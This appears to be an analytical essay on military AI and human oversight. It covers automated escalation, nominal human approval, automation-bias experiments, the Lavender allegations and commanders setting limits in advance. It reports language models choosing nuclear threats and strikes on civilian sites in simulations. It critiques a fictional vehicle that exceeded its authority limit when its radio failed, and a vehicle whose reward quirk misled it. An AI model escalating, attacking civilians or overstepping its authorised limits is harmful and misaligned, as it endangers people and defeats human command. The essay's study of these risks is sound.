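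Lim does see a reason Chinese practice might depart from doctrine. Purges have left only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission filled, and President Xi Jinping may hope that software can compensate for commanders he does not trust. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, likewise suggests that Chinese leaders could turn to automated command to get around disloyal officers. But officers who fear the next purge may exaggerate how ready their units are, and Lim points out that decision support built on their reports would reproduce the exaggeration. This would affect targeting software much less, because it works mainly from sensor data.

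Chinese planners also worry about falling behind. Another CSET study finds that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI, and likens their discussions to Cold War fears of a "missile gap". If each side automates because it believes the other already has, the third premise could come true without either side wanting it to.

### Two fast systems

If both sides remove the human step, neither gains a speed advantage, and both lose a chance to stop a mistake. Suppose two rival warships meet during a crisis. One ship's software jams any radar that appears to be guiding a missile towards it. The other ship's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the source, and the first ship fires back. The officers who approved each rule may have thought it sensible, but one false radar reading could start a battle that neither side chose and that might be over within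 a minute.

White compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The comparison is useful but probably too optimistic. An exchange can suspend trading for everyone and cancel mistaken trades, but rival navies have no shared authority to halt them and cannot undo a missile strike.

White wants automatic circuit-breakers and systems that default to restraint when uncertain. In the two-ship example, a circuit-breaker on either ship might end the exchange early, because each step depends on a response from the other side. But the ship that stops first may be the one that sinks, so the competitive argument gives each navy a reason to set its breaker to trip late.

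According to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, many Chinese experts have a similar fear, that conflict could escalate rapidly and uncontrollably, possibly even to nuclear war. Simonetti and Tripodi worry about a slower route to war, in which fast, remote weapons tempt political leaders to bypass their staffs and attack first, "not because they must but because they can".

### Language models in simulated crises

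Researchers have begun to study escalation by having language models make the decisions in simulated crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choices. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

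No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and strategic nuclear attacks happened rarely. In games against other models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Each model played only twelve games against the others, so these win rates could easily change with more games. But they suggest that a model's behaviour without time pressure may be a poor guide to its behaviour under it.

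Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much larger but simpler test. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times with the answers in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Two Chinese models were at the extremes: ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of its answers, and GLM did so in 23%. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, although it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

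All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, so an officer who asked again might well get different advice. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

These rates do not show how often a real system would escalate. The scenarios have no agreed right answers, and the models had to choose from a fixed list. In practice, a model would more likely advise an officer than run a country. It is hard to judge whether 23% is high without knowing what officials would choose in the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues mention one earlier comparison, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China without nuclear options. None of this tests speed directly. Payne's models played in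 rounds and wrote out their reasoning before each move, and Jensen's answered single questions. Both setups are very different from two weapon systems reacting to each other in fractions of a second.

### An agreed pause

States could try to escape the race by agreeing on a minimum time between a machine's recommendation and an attack. The five-second rule from Americans for Responsible Innovation is a national version of this idea, a US law with waivers available to commanders. The group concedes that the rule would put US forces at a disadvantage against an enemy without one, but replies that US forces already cope with delays from slow networks. This is not very reassuring, because the five seconds would add to those delays.

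An agreement would answer the competitive argument better, since both sides would have to wait. But neither could easily check that the other was waiting, so each would have reason to suspect cheating. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count missiles, but a five-second pause is a software setting. An outside observer of a 12-minute strike couldn't tell whether an officer spent one of those minutes thinking or the rocket crew was slow. A government could show inspectors the pause and remove it later, or alter its logs, and few armed forces would let a rival read their targeting software.

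A five-second delay would also do little to stop two automated forces from escalating. If they take 20 actions in turn at one second each, the exchange lasts 20 seconds. Adding five seconds to each action stretches it to two minutes, which is still too short for either government to work out what is happening.

An agreement to keep ships farther apart would be easier to verify, because each side can track the other's ships. Every extra 60 km adds a minute to the flight of a missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second, though the target's crew gains that minute only if it can detect the launch.

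States make some promises that outsiders cannot check. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying words, that people will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A government has its own reasons to keep that promise, since faulty software could start an unwanted nuclear war. The same reasoning supports a pause before conventional strikes on targets that will still be there a minute later. An armed force that wants to catch its own mistakes can adopt such a pause without knowing what its rivals do.

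## When a person's approval of a machine's proposal is a decision

A pause before a strike catches mistakes only if someone uses it to decide whether to approve the proposal. An officer can spend a full minute on a proposal and learn nothing about whether it is right, while another may see within five seconds that the supposed missile launcher has a crane on the back.

### Meaningful human control and nominal approval

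Meaningful human control is the standard that a person must have enough understanding, time and power to intervene for control to be real. The wording varies, but most versions share similar requirements. The person must understand what the system does and what the target is, have time to think about it, and be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. Someone must have tested the system in conditions like the present ones, so that its users know how often it goes wrong and in what way. Someone must also be accountable for the result.

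American policy is looser. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Santoro, a professor of management, points out in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the directive does not require a person in the loop for every engagement.

Approval is nominal when the person giving it lacks the information, the time or the authority to judge the proposal and reject it. Suppose an officer has to approve a strike on a launcher in a valley, which the system located by merging two reports. She may have an hour to check, but she can't find out that both reports came from the same drone if the system kept only its merged estimate. Or she may have the original images but also four hundred other proposals waiting. Or she may have the images and the time, but her commander has told the staff to treat the software's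 output as an order. The log would show the same approval in all three cases.

Even an officer with plenty of time and information can approve a proposal without thinking about it, just as a platoon commander can relay an order unchanged. Looking at which proposals reviewers refuse helps show whether their approval is a real decision.

### Refusals and what they show

The number of refusals shows little on its own about whether people are checking a machine's proposals. A careful reviewer of excellent software would refuse almost nothing, while one who turned down every tenth proposal to look diligent would be useless despite a respectable record. Still, if a headquarters has approved all of its software's last 5,000 proposals, probably nobody is really checking them, because it is hard to believe that the software is never wrong.

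The proposals a person refuses must be mainly the wrong ones, and checking this requires a way to tell which proposals are wrong. Damage assessment can help if the target was a vehicle, since a wrecked lorry is usually still recognisable, but it seldom shows whether a dead man belonged to an armed group. A force can also have a second team study a random sample of proposals without time pressure, or plant proposals it knows to be false during exercises. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags.

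Reviewers are also more likely to catch errors if they have evidence that did not come from the software, such as a patrol's report. The original image helps too, because a person may read it differently than the software did. The software's confidence score does not help, because it is usually high for the mistakes that reach the reviewer.

Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals and 10% of them are wrong. With no review, the force attacks 100 wrong targets. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors, 70 wrong proposals pass, and if they catch 80%, 20 pass. But reviewers will also refuse some of the 900 correct proposals, and the table adds invented rates for these refusals.

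| Review | Wrong targets attacked | Correct targets refused | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Hasty: catches 30% of errors, refuses 1% of correct proposals | 70 | 9 | 7.3% |
| Careful: catches 80% of errors, refuses 10% of correct proposals | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |
| Random: refuses 30% of everything | 70 | 270 | 10% |

The random reviewer refuses 300 proposals, far more than any other reviewer, and the attacks that go ahead are no more accurate than they would be without review. The force hits fewer wrong targets only because it attacks less.

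Whether it is worth refusing 90 correct targets to avoid 80 wrong ones depends on the targets. Staff who wrongly refuse a bridge can look at it again tomorrow, but if a ship's crew refuses to fire at a real incoming missile, the missile may hit the ship.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it leaves out. People made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a force cuts its software's error rate from 10% to 5%, but its reviewers relax and catch 30% of errors instead of 80%, then 35 wrong proposals in 1,000 get through instead of 20. At an error rate of 2%, reviewers who catch 30% would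 let only 14 through, so a large enough improvement in the software still helps.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Researchers studied automation bias in military software long before the current systems existed. Cummings wrote about it in 2004, in connection with retargeting Tomahawk cruise missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

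Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After answering, they usually received advice from an adviser described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

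They switched their answers 23% of the time. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. That is plausible, but the differences are modest, and switching is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing does no worse by taking advice.

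In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed it and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These rates are based on all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

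Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, and people who are sure of their own answer have less reason to change it. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets did, when chatbots were not yet common.

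The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but here the advice was wrong equally often under either description. An officer who relies on a supplier's assurance that its software has been thoroughly tested could make the same mistake.

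Kahn and colleagues also report a high rate of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. By their count, both groups refused correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, that should be only about half of the rounds with advice. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, makes about 520 rounds with advice, and Kahn and colleagues counted 516. The count therefore seems to include many rounds in which the cadet was right, the AI agreed, and there was no reason to switch, so the 45% figure is weak evidence of how many good targets a cautious reviewer would refuse.

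The *Vincennes* has been cited as a real case of algorithm aversion, on the grounds that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner as civilian. But Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so there was no such identification to reject. The crew's mistake was overlooking correct altitude data.

These results don't show how serving officers behave. The cadets were about 23 on average, and Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants and with officers in mid-career or later. The task also differed greatly from headquarters work. It had two possible answers, and in the easier rounds participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. Targeting officers have no such guide for recognizing a member of an armed group in phone records. However, they may have hours for a planned strike, colleagues to consult, and a much stronger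 reason to be careful. The experiments also couldn't measure whether people miss things that the software doesn't flag.

Perhaps the most important difference is that participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. In a headquarters, the officer normally sees the software's proposal first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent view. So the experiments may understate automation bias in real reviews. When there is time, a headquarters might reduce that bias by using the same order as the experiments. The reviewer would see the image without the label, record what they think it is, and only then see the software's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found independent verification among the most effective ways to reduce automation bias.

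By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training people who use or approve the use of military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. The West Point results mildly support this approach, but an experiment that trained some cadets and not others would provide much better evidence.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation of approval in name only concerns Lavender, the Israeli software that scores people in Gaza. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. The officers had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

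In earlier wars, according to these officers, the army bombed only senior militants in their homes, after a long check of each person's identity, rank and whereabouts. After the attack, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. Analysts could not have checked tens of thousands of people that thoroughly. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

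About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were connected to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the reasons for each selection or the raw intelligence. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He felt he contributed only "a stamp of approval". The officers said the only check they had to make on a suspected junior militant's identity was that the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. They still had to consider the expected civilian deaths, but two of them said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant.

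If the 90% figure held for the whole list, Lavender marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake. The error rate may have been higher than 10% at times. B. said that on days when officers ran out of targets, they lowered the score needed for an attack, and that Lavender then began to include police and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one. An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

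The army had, in a sense, tested the system, and found an error rate of one in ten. It used this result to justify dropping the individual checks, though the same result could equally have been a reason to keep them. One officer defended the policy by saying that junior militants were not worth the staff time. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

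Checking that the target was a man could catch some mistakes. If 100 of every 1,000 people on the list were there by mistake, and 30 of those 100 were women, listening to the target's voice would catch those 30 and reject almost no correct targets. The voice would also be evidence that Lavender's score did not supply. But the officer would have decided only whether the target was a man, not whether he was a militant. According to B., most mistakes happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check could not catch any of these, so it probably caught well below 30% of mistakes.

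The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected much of this in a reply to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and the supposed system is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. UPI (2024) reports that a military spokesman publicly defended the use of Lavender a few days after the investigation appeared.

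Some of this is compatible with what the officers described, since an army can have a directive requiring independent examination that nobody in a targeting room follows. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the military does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In a 2023 lecture, whose recording and slides Abraham obtained, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. He said his staff chose the threshold and stressed that people made the final decisions.

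The well-known 20-second figure is limited evidence because it is one officer's account of his own work. In +972 Magazine's podcast episode *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says he wants at least three sources, and often four or five, for a claim that rests only on testimony. The report that officers only had to check that the target was a man seems to have that support, since he attributes it to several officers. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post article, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. That would shift some of the responsibility from the officer at the screen to whoever set that level.

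Outsiders have established little else. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the military's systems. The most useful records would show which proposals officers refused and what was later learned about the people they approved as targets.

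### The conveyor belt and the white van

Some critics think we should expect such failures from human approval in a fast war. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the U.S. Army War College, compare the reviewer to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. She gets a job wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt, and when the belt speeds up, she can't keep up and hides unwrapped chocolates in her mouth and hat. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and calls for the belt to run faster.

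Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to improvise in similar ways. They may bundle many small recommendations into one approval, and so no longer know exactly what they are approving. They may accept whatever the software recommends. Or they may change its settings without permission, for example by hiding detail or letting it make more decisions automatically. Any of these workarounds would preserve an illusion of human control, and the officers' superiors might not find out until something went badly wrong. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to make lethal decisions without people are probably inevitable.

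In some research, people judged job applicants to be less human, for instance less capable of complex thought, when they believed an algorithm had selected the applicants. If the same is true of targets, a reviewer may take less care over a person whom software has nominated, but this is speculative because hiring is very different from deciding whom to bomb.

The prediction about improvisation is plausible, but the paper's main example from a real war doesn't fit it well. The paper quotes the Lavender officers, including B.'s remark about being a stamp of approval. Yet B. described a shortage of targets, and said of the demands for more, "They really shouted at us." The officers lowered the threshold because their superiors wanted targets faster, not because they were unable to slow the machine down. Automating the approval would not have reduced that pressure.

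Hill and Gerras have a stronger case when the flow of proposals cannot be slowed, as in a missile salvo. Their worry about delay is also fair, because the target may have moved by the time a person approves the attack. But removing a hasty reviewer does not make the software more accurate. In the example of 1,000 proposals, removing the reviewer would raise the number of wrong targets attacked from 70 to 100.

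Santoro objects to last-minute overrides for a different reason. Suppose intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a white van appears that may contain explosives or a family. Clues such as how it moves and where it has been are either regular enough to build into a model or so vague that a frightened, tired operator is likely to misread them. If the situation is too unusual for a model trained on a great deal of data, he doubts that one person under extreme pressure will do better. He would have people decide in advance what balance to accept between missed threats and harm to civilians. During operations, they would watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing its individual decisions.

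Santoro is right that somebody has to choose that balance, and that a junior officer with a few seconds is badly placed to choose it. But changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, while a reviewer with good evidence can reduce one kind without causing nearly as much of the other. In the valley, raising the threshold cut the number of lorries flagged from 90 to 18, but it also cut the number of launchers flagged from 90 to 60. If the commander instead kept the low threshold and added a reviewer who caught 80% of the lorries and wrongly refused 5% of the launchers, the same 18 lorries would remain, along with about 85 launchers instead of 60.

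Much therefore depends on whether the reviewer has such evidence. Santoro's argument is explicitly about an operator under extreme time pressure who knows no more than the system does. That describes a sailor watching a close-in gun quite well, but not an analyst who can open the original image or an officer who has just heard by radio that the van belongs to a clinic. Someone could in principle add the clinic to the model, but that helps only if they do it before the van appears.

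His proposal to monitor the whole system also depends on individual reviews. If reviewers suddenly refuse many more lorries than usual, the detector may have begun to fail. Without those reviews, the monitor would have to wait for damage reports, which may not reveal the mistake.

### What a weak check is worth

If 100 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong, a hasty review that catches 30% of the errors prevents 30 wrong attacks. If each attack would have destroyed a house with a family inside, a few hours of an officer's time saves many lives. Critics are right that such a review is not control in any strong sense, but that is a poor reason to abolish it unless something better replaces it or the delay does more harm than the review prevents.

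Review also slows the pace of attacks, though a 20-second check hardly does. If each check takes 15 minutes, the first damage estimates may come back before the force has repeated a mistake many times. The delay is an advantage in a campaign of planned strikes, but it would be a serious drawback for a unit trying to hit launchers that move every few minutes.

A weak check can do harm if commanders rely on it too much. Suppose a commander would normally require software with an error rate of at most 10%, but accepts 15% because an officer approves every target. If the officer catches 30% of the errors, 105 wrong targets in 1,000 get through, compared with at most 100 under the stricter standard with no officer. The commander can guard against this by planting errors to measure the share that reviewers catch, then choosing the software and its threshold on the assumption that reviewers will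 miss the rest.

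## Setting limits in advance instead of deciding each engagement

A commander who sets a targeting program's threshold assuming that reviewers will miss some errors decides part of every engagement in advance. Some military writers would have people decide nearly all of it in advance, by setting the operation's purpose, target types, area, and duration, and the conditions under which a machine must get new orders. Within those limits, the machine would act without anyone approving each attack.

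Suppose enemy launchers in a valley threaten a port where supply ships are unloading. A commander releases a group of armed drones that can find and attack launchers by themselves.

| Limit | The commander's order | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the port while the ships unload | The ships leave early and the attacks go on |
| Target type | Mobile missile launchers | A crane lorry looks like a launcher |
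| Area | A stretch of the valley 10 km long | Refugees walk into it |
| Duration | Two hours | A ceasefire starts after one |
| Conditions for asking | Ask before attacking anything outside the area | The message doesn't get through |

The commander can spend a day with a lawyer and a map writing the order that sets these limits, while an officer who approves individual attacks may have only seconds. The limits still apply when the enemy jams the radio. Missile defence crews already work this way when they choose an automatic mode. But the commander writes the order before anyone has seen the particular vehicles the drones will find or the people next to them.

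### Directives, intent and weightings

Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, according to Hepworth and colleagues. She modelled the idea on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments to give or withhold if the patient can no longer decide. In her military version, the advance control directive, people authorise bounded actions for a range of scenarios, and the machine carries out whichever action fits the situation. The aim is to keep people responsible without requiring them to intervene constantly.

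The medical comparison helps explain the idea but also suggests two problems. A doctor at the bedside can notice that a directive doesn't fit the patient's illness, but an autonomous weapon may have nobody in that position. A commander's directive also puts other people at risk, whereas patients accept risks mainly for themselves.

Hepworth and colleagues use the same term for something looser. In their version, the commander states an intent and some limits, as in mission command, and the machine works out its own actions, including ones nobody listed. It may also split the mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. Hepworth and colleagues argue that human control of each action wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can attack. They summarise their approach as human command with AI-supported control.

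Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, propose a more technical version in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They think a person who approves only the final strike is involved too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little choice. Approving every step would be too slow. They would instead build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weightings that apply throughout an operation.

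They describe a system's behaviour as a mixture of components that change at different rates, much as a sound is a mixture of low and high notes. The slow components include the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast ones are reactions to local conditions. *A*(*f*) is the system's own behaviour at frequency *f*, and *W*(*f*) is the weighting. Together they give the behaviour that results, *S*(*f*), presumably by multiplication:

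*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

This works like the equaliser on a stereo. A weighting of 0.2 at some frequency would leave a fifth of the system's activity there.

However, how often something changes is a poor guide to how much weight it should get. A ban on attacking schools may stay the same for years, while a school bus may stop beside a launcher for 30 seconds. Giving less weight to the fast components could make the software slower to react to the bus. Annett and Giordano would let the weighting vary with context, but then something has to recognise the bus first. They report no test, and they use *S*(*f*) to mean the resulting behaviour in the text but "supervisory constraints" in a figure caption. The formula is probably best understood as a metaphor.

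Annett and Giordano also want authority to be divided by degree between the person and the machine, rather than held entirely by one of them. That may suit the positioning of forces, but an attack either happens or doesn't. Suppose software scores each possible attack by its military value and subtracts 50 points if civilians are close. The penalty would stop an attack worth 40 points but not one worth 60, while a flat prohibition would stop both. Their scheme allows prohibitions, since it includes constraints as well as weightings, but a commander would need to know whether a constraint or a weighting protects a particular clinic.

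If a launcher is parked beside a clinic, a machine with advance control directives can attack only if a directive covers that case, so this approach depends most on the foresight of the people who write the directives. A machine working from intent relies most on its own interpretation of what the commander would want. A weighted system will always produce an answer, but the answer may be hard to predict.

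### A 7% detour

Hepworth and colleagues explain their version with a fictional evacuation. A wounded soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle, which avoids taking more soldiers out of the fight. The vehicle proposes a fast route over open ground, a partly covered one and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

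The trail is drier than expected and the vehicle raises dust, so it slows down. That adds 2–3%, which is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the trail, and the way around adds 7%. The vehicle reports this to the commander and adds that the casualty is stable, but the message fails. It takes the detour anyway and sends a second message to say so. The commander receives the report partway through the detour, notes that the vehicle has exceeded its limit for the sake of the wider mission, and approves. The soldier reaches the hospital.

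Hepworth and colleagues call this disciplined initiative, the military term for independent action that stays within the commander's intent. Read literally, the order was not breached, because it told the vehicle to notify the commander, not to wait for an answer, and the vehicle tried to give that notice. But Hepworth and colleagues treat 5% as the limit of the vehicle's authority and describe the detour as originally unapproved, so on their account it was a breach. If the trip was supposed to take 40 minutes, the limit was two minutes, and the detour took 48 seconds longer than that. The breach was probably justified, since few commanders would want to keep a casualty waiting to avoid a 48-second overrun.

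The commander's later approval shows that the commander, once informed, agreed with the choice. It does not change what the vehicle had authority to do when it set off. The story also leaves out some options, such as driving back to the last place with a signal and asking from there, which could have been reasonable if that place was a minute away. If the 7% came on top of the time the vehicle had already lost to the dust, the total delay was 9–10%, or nearly four minutes. A limit on each deviation and a limit on the total delay are different orders, and a commander speaking under fire could easily confuse them.

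The underlying problem is that the order included no instruction for what the vehicle should do if nobody answered. Hepworth and colleagues had it relax the limit, and call this a "failsafe-mode action". In engineering, a fail-safe system usually goes into its least dangerous state when something breaks, as when a lift's brakes clamp after its cable snaps. The vehicle was instead allowed to do more when its radio failed. That may be right for an ambulance, because stopping could kill the patient.

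### The same order for an armed drone

Suppose one of the drones in the valley finds a launcher 200 metres past the end of its 10 km area. It has to ask before attacking there, but its message doesn't get through. The purpose is clear, the launcher may be about to fire at the port, and 200 metres is only 2% of the area's length. The drone attacks, and the commander approves afterwards.

The ambulance's commander learned of the detour in time to turn the vehicle around, but the drone's commander can't reverse an explosion. The limits also served different purposes. The 5% was a rough estimate of how much delay the commander would tolerate without being told, and going slightly over it did slightly more harm. The edge of the attack area may have been set where it is because a clinic or a friendly patrol is just beyond it. In that case, the first 200 metres outside could be the most dangerous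 place to attack, and the drone may have only the boundary on a map, without the reason for it.

Approval after the fact is also likely to depend on luck. The commander will probably describe the attack as initiative if the drone destroyed the launcher and hurt nobody else, but as a breach if it also hit the clinic, even though the drone had the same information and did the same thing in both cases.

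If a weapon's limits loosen whenever it loses contact, an enemy can loosen them by jamming the radio. An enemy might do this to provoke an attack on civilians or to draw the drones towards decoys.

Holding fire is also risky, because the launcher might sink a ship with its crew aboard while the drone circles and waits. A commander who worries about this could order the drones to pursue launchers up to 500 metres outside the area if nobody answers, except on the side with the clinic. But the commander has to think of this new limit beforehand, and the drone must still do something when it reaches the new edge. The order should therefore state, for each limit, what the machine does if nobody answers its request. The default should be to hold fire on targets that are not about to hit anyone.

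### Whether the machine applies what the commander meant

A patrol leader who hears that the ships have left the port will probably realise that the launchers matter less. A drone can reach the same conclusion only if somebody has connected the purpose to something it can detect, or if it can work out the connection itself.

Researchers have tried to write intent in forms that machines can use. Hepworth and colleagues mention JSwarm, which is a language for commanding robot swarms based on the Aboriginal Australian language Jingulu, and Onto4MAT, which is a formal vocabulary for roles, constraints and decisions. But they acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, with questionnaires. They also acknowledge that nobody has defined, formalised or measured a machine's understanding in this setting.

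This makes Hepworth and colleagues' optimism hard to justify. In a 2020 assessment published by the Association of the United States Army, Bunker rated machines "yes and no" on shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They cite recent advances in AI and a review of the literature, but rely heavily on the evacuation story. They decided how the vehicle would behave in that story, so it can illustrate success but isn't evidence that a real vehicle would succeed.

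Another of their examples shows how a misunderstanding could go unnoticed. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant, and the soldiers start to treat it like a pet. It does this because a quirk in its reward function, the score it tries to maximise, makes it favour familiar data when choosing which beacon to follow. As long as the sergeant is going the right way, the vehicle appears to work as intended. The soldiers might discover the mistake only when the sergeant goes somewhere the vehicle shouldn't.

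In the evacuation story, the vehicle repeats its orders back, including the route and the main constraints. This would catch a misheard number, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than Sherman's reply to Grant, because software can restate an instruction fluently and still apply it badly. A better check would give the machine 200 invented situations and compare its choices with the commander's. If they disagreed about ten, the commander could review those cases before deciding whether to release the machine.

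Delegation from machine to machine adds chances for error. If each handover preserves the important part of the commander's intent 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, three handovers preserve it about 86% of the time. A commander could limit this risk by forbidding machines to delegate any decision to attack.

### When the situation changes

The evacuation vehicle encountered unusual dust, a fallen tree and a radio dead zone on one trip. Hepworth and colleagues presumably included all three to make the story interesting, but real operations also involve surprises, and an enemy will deliberately cause some of them.

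Short missions help because they leave less time for things to change before a person has to look again. Suppose something that would alter the commander's order happens on average once every five hours, and is equally likely at any moment. The chance that nothing of the kind happens during a mission of *t* hours is e^(−*t*/5), which is about 90% for half an hour, 67% for two hours and 14% for ten. The five-hour figure is invented, and a quiet stretch of ocean would be more stable than a town. The commander can set a time limit without foreseeing what will change, and needs only a rough idea of how soon something might.

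A small area also helps, because staff can check 10 km of valley more thoroughly than a whole province. Limiting the number of attacks helps too. If the drones may attack only three vehicles before someone looks at the results, a faulty detector can cause at most three wrong attacks. But all these limits reduce what the machine can achieve. If a commander sets them so tightly that the drones must report back every few minutes, the arrangement is close to ordinary human approval and loses most of its speed.

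An enemy can also learn the limits by watching. If drones never attack within 100 metres of a building, the enemy will park its launchers beside buildings. A human reviewer who sees the pattern may devise a response the same day, but a preset rule stays the same until somebody changes it, and changing it quickly could mean skipping the careful work that made it attractive.

### Whether machines keep to their limits

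Even a well-written limit is useless if the machine does not follow it. Most of the evidence on whether machines follow such limits comes from language models, which armed forces are buying for planning. These models are quite different from the guidance software in most weapons.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether models choose unlawful targets in a simulated air conflict. In each run, six fictional countries, all played by the same model, chose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. Fifteen of the 30 available actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, ten times in each of three regions.

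| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian site | Average number of such strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

A run allowed up to 252 actions, so a player who took all of them at random would have attacked about 42 civilian sites. All three models attacked far fewer, and even LLaMA chose a civilian site at most about once in 70 available actions. But a machine that takes many actions will break a rule often even if it rarely does so on any one action, and a single attack on a hospital does a great deal of harm.

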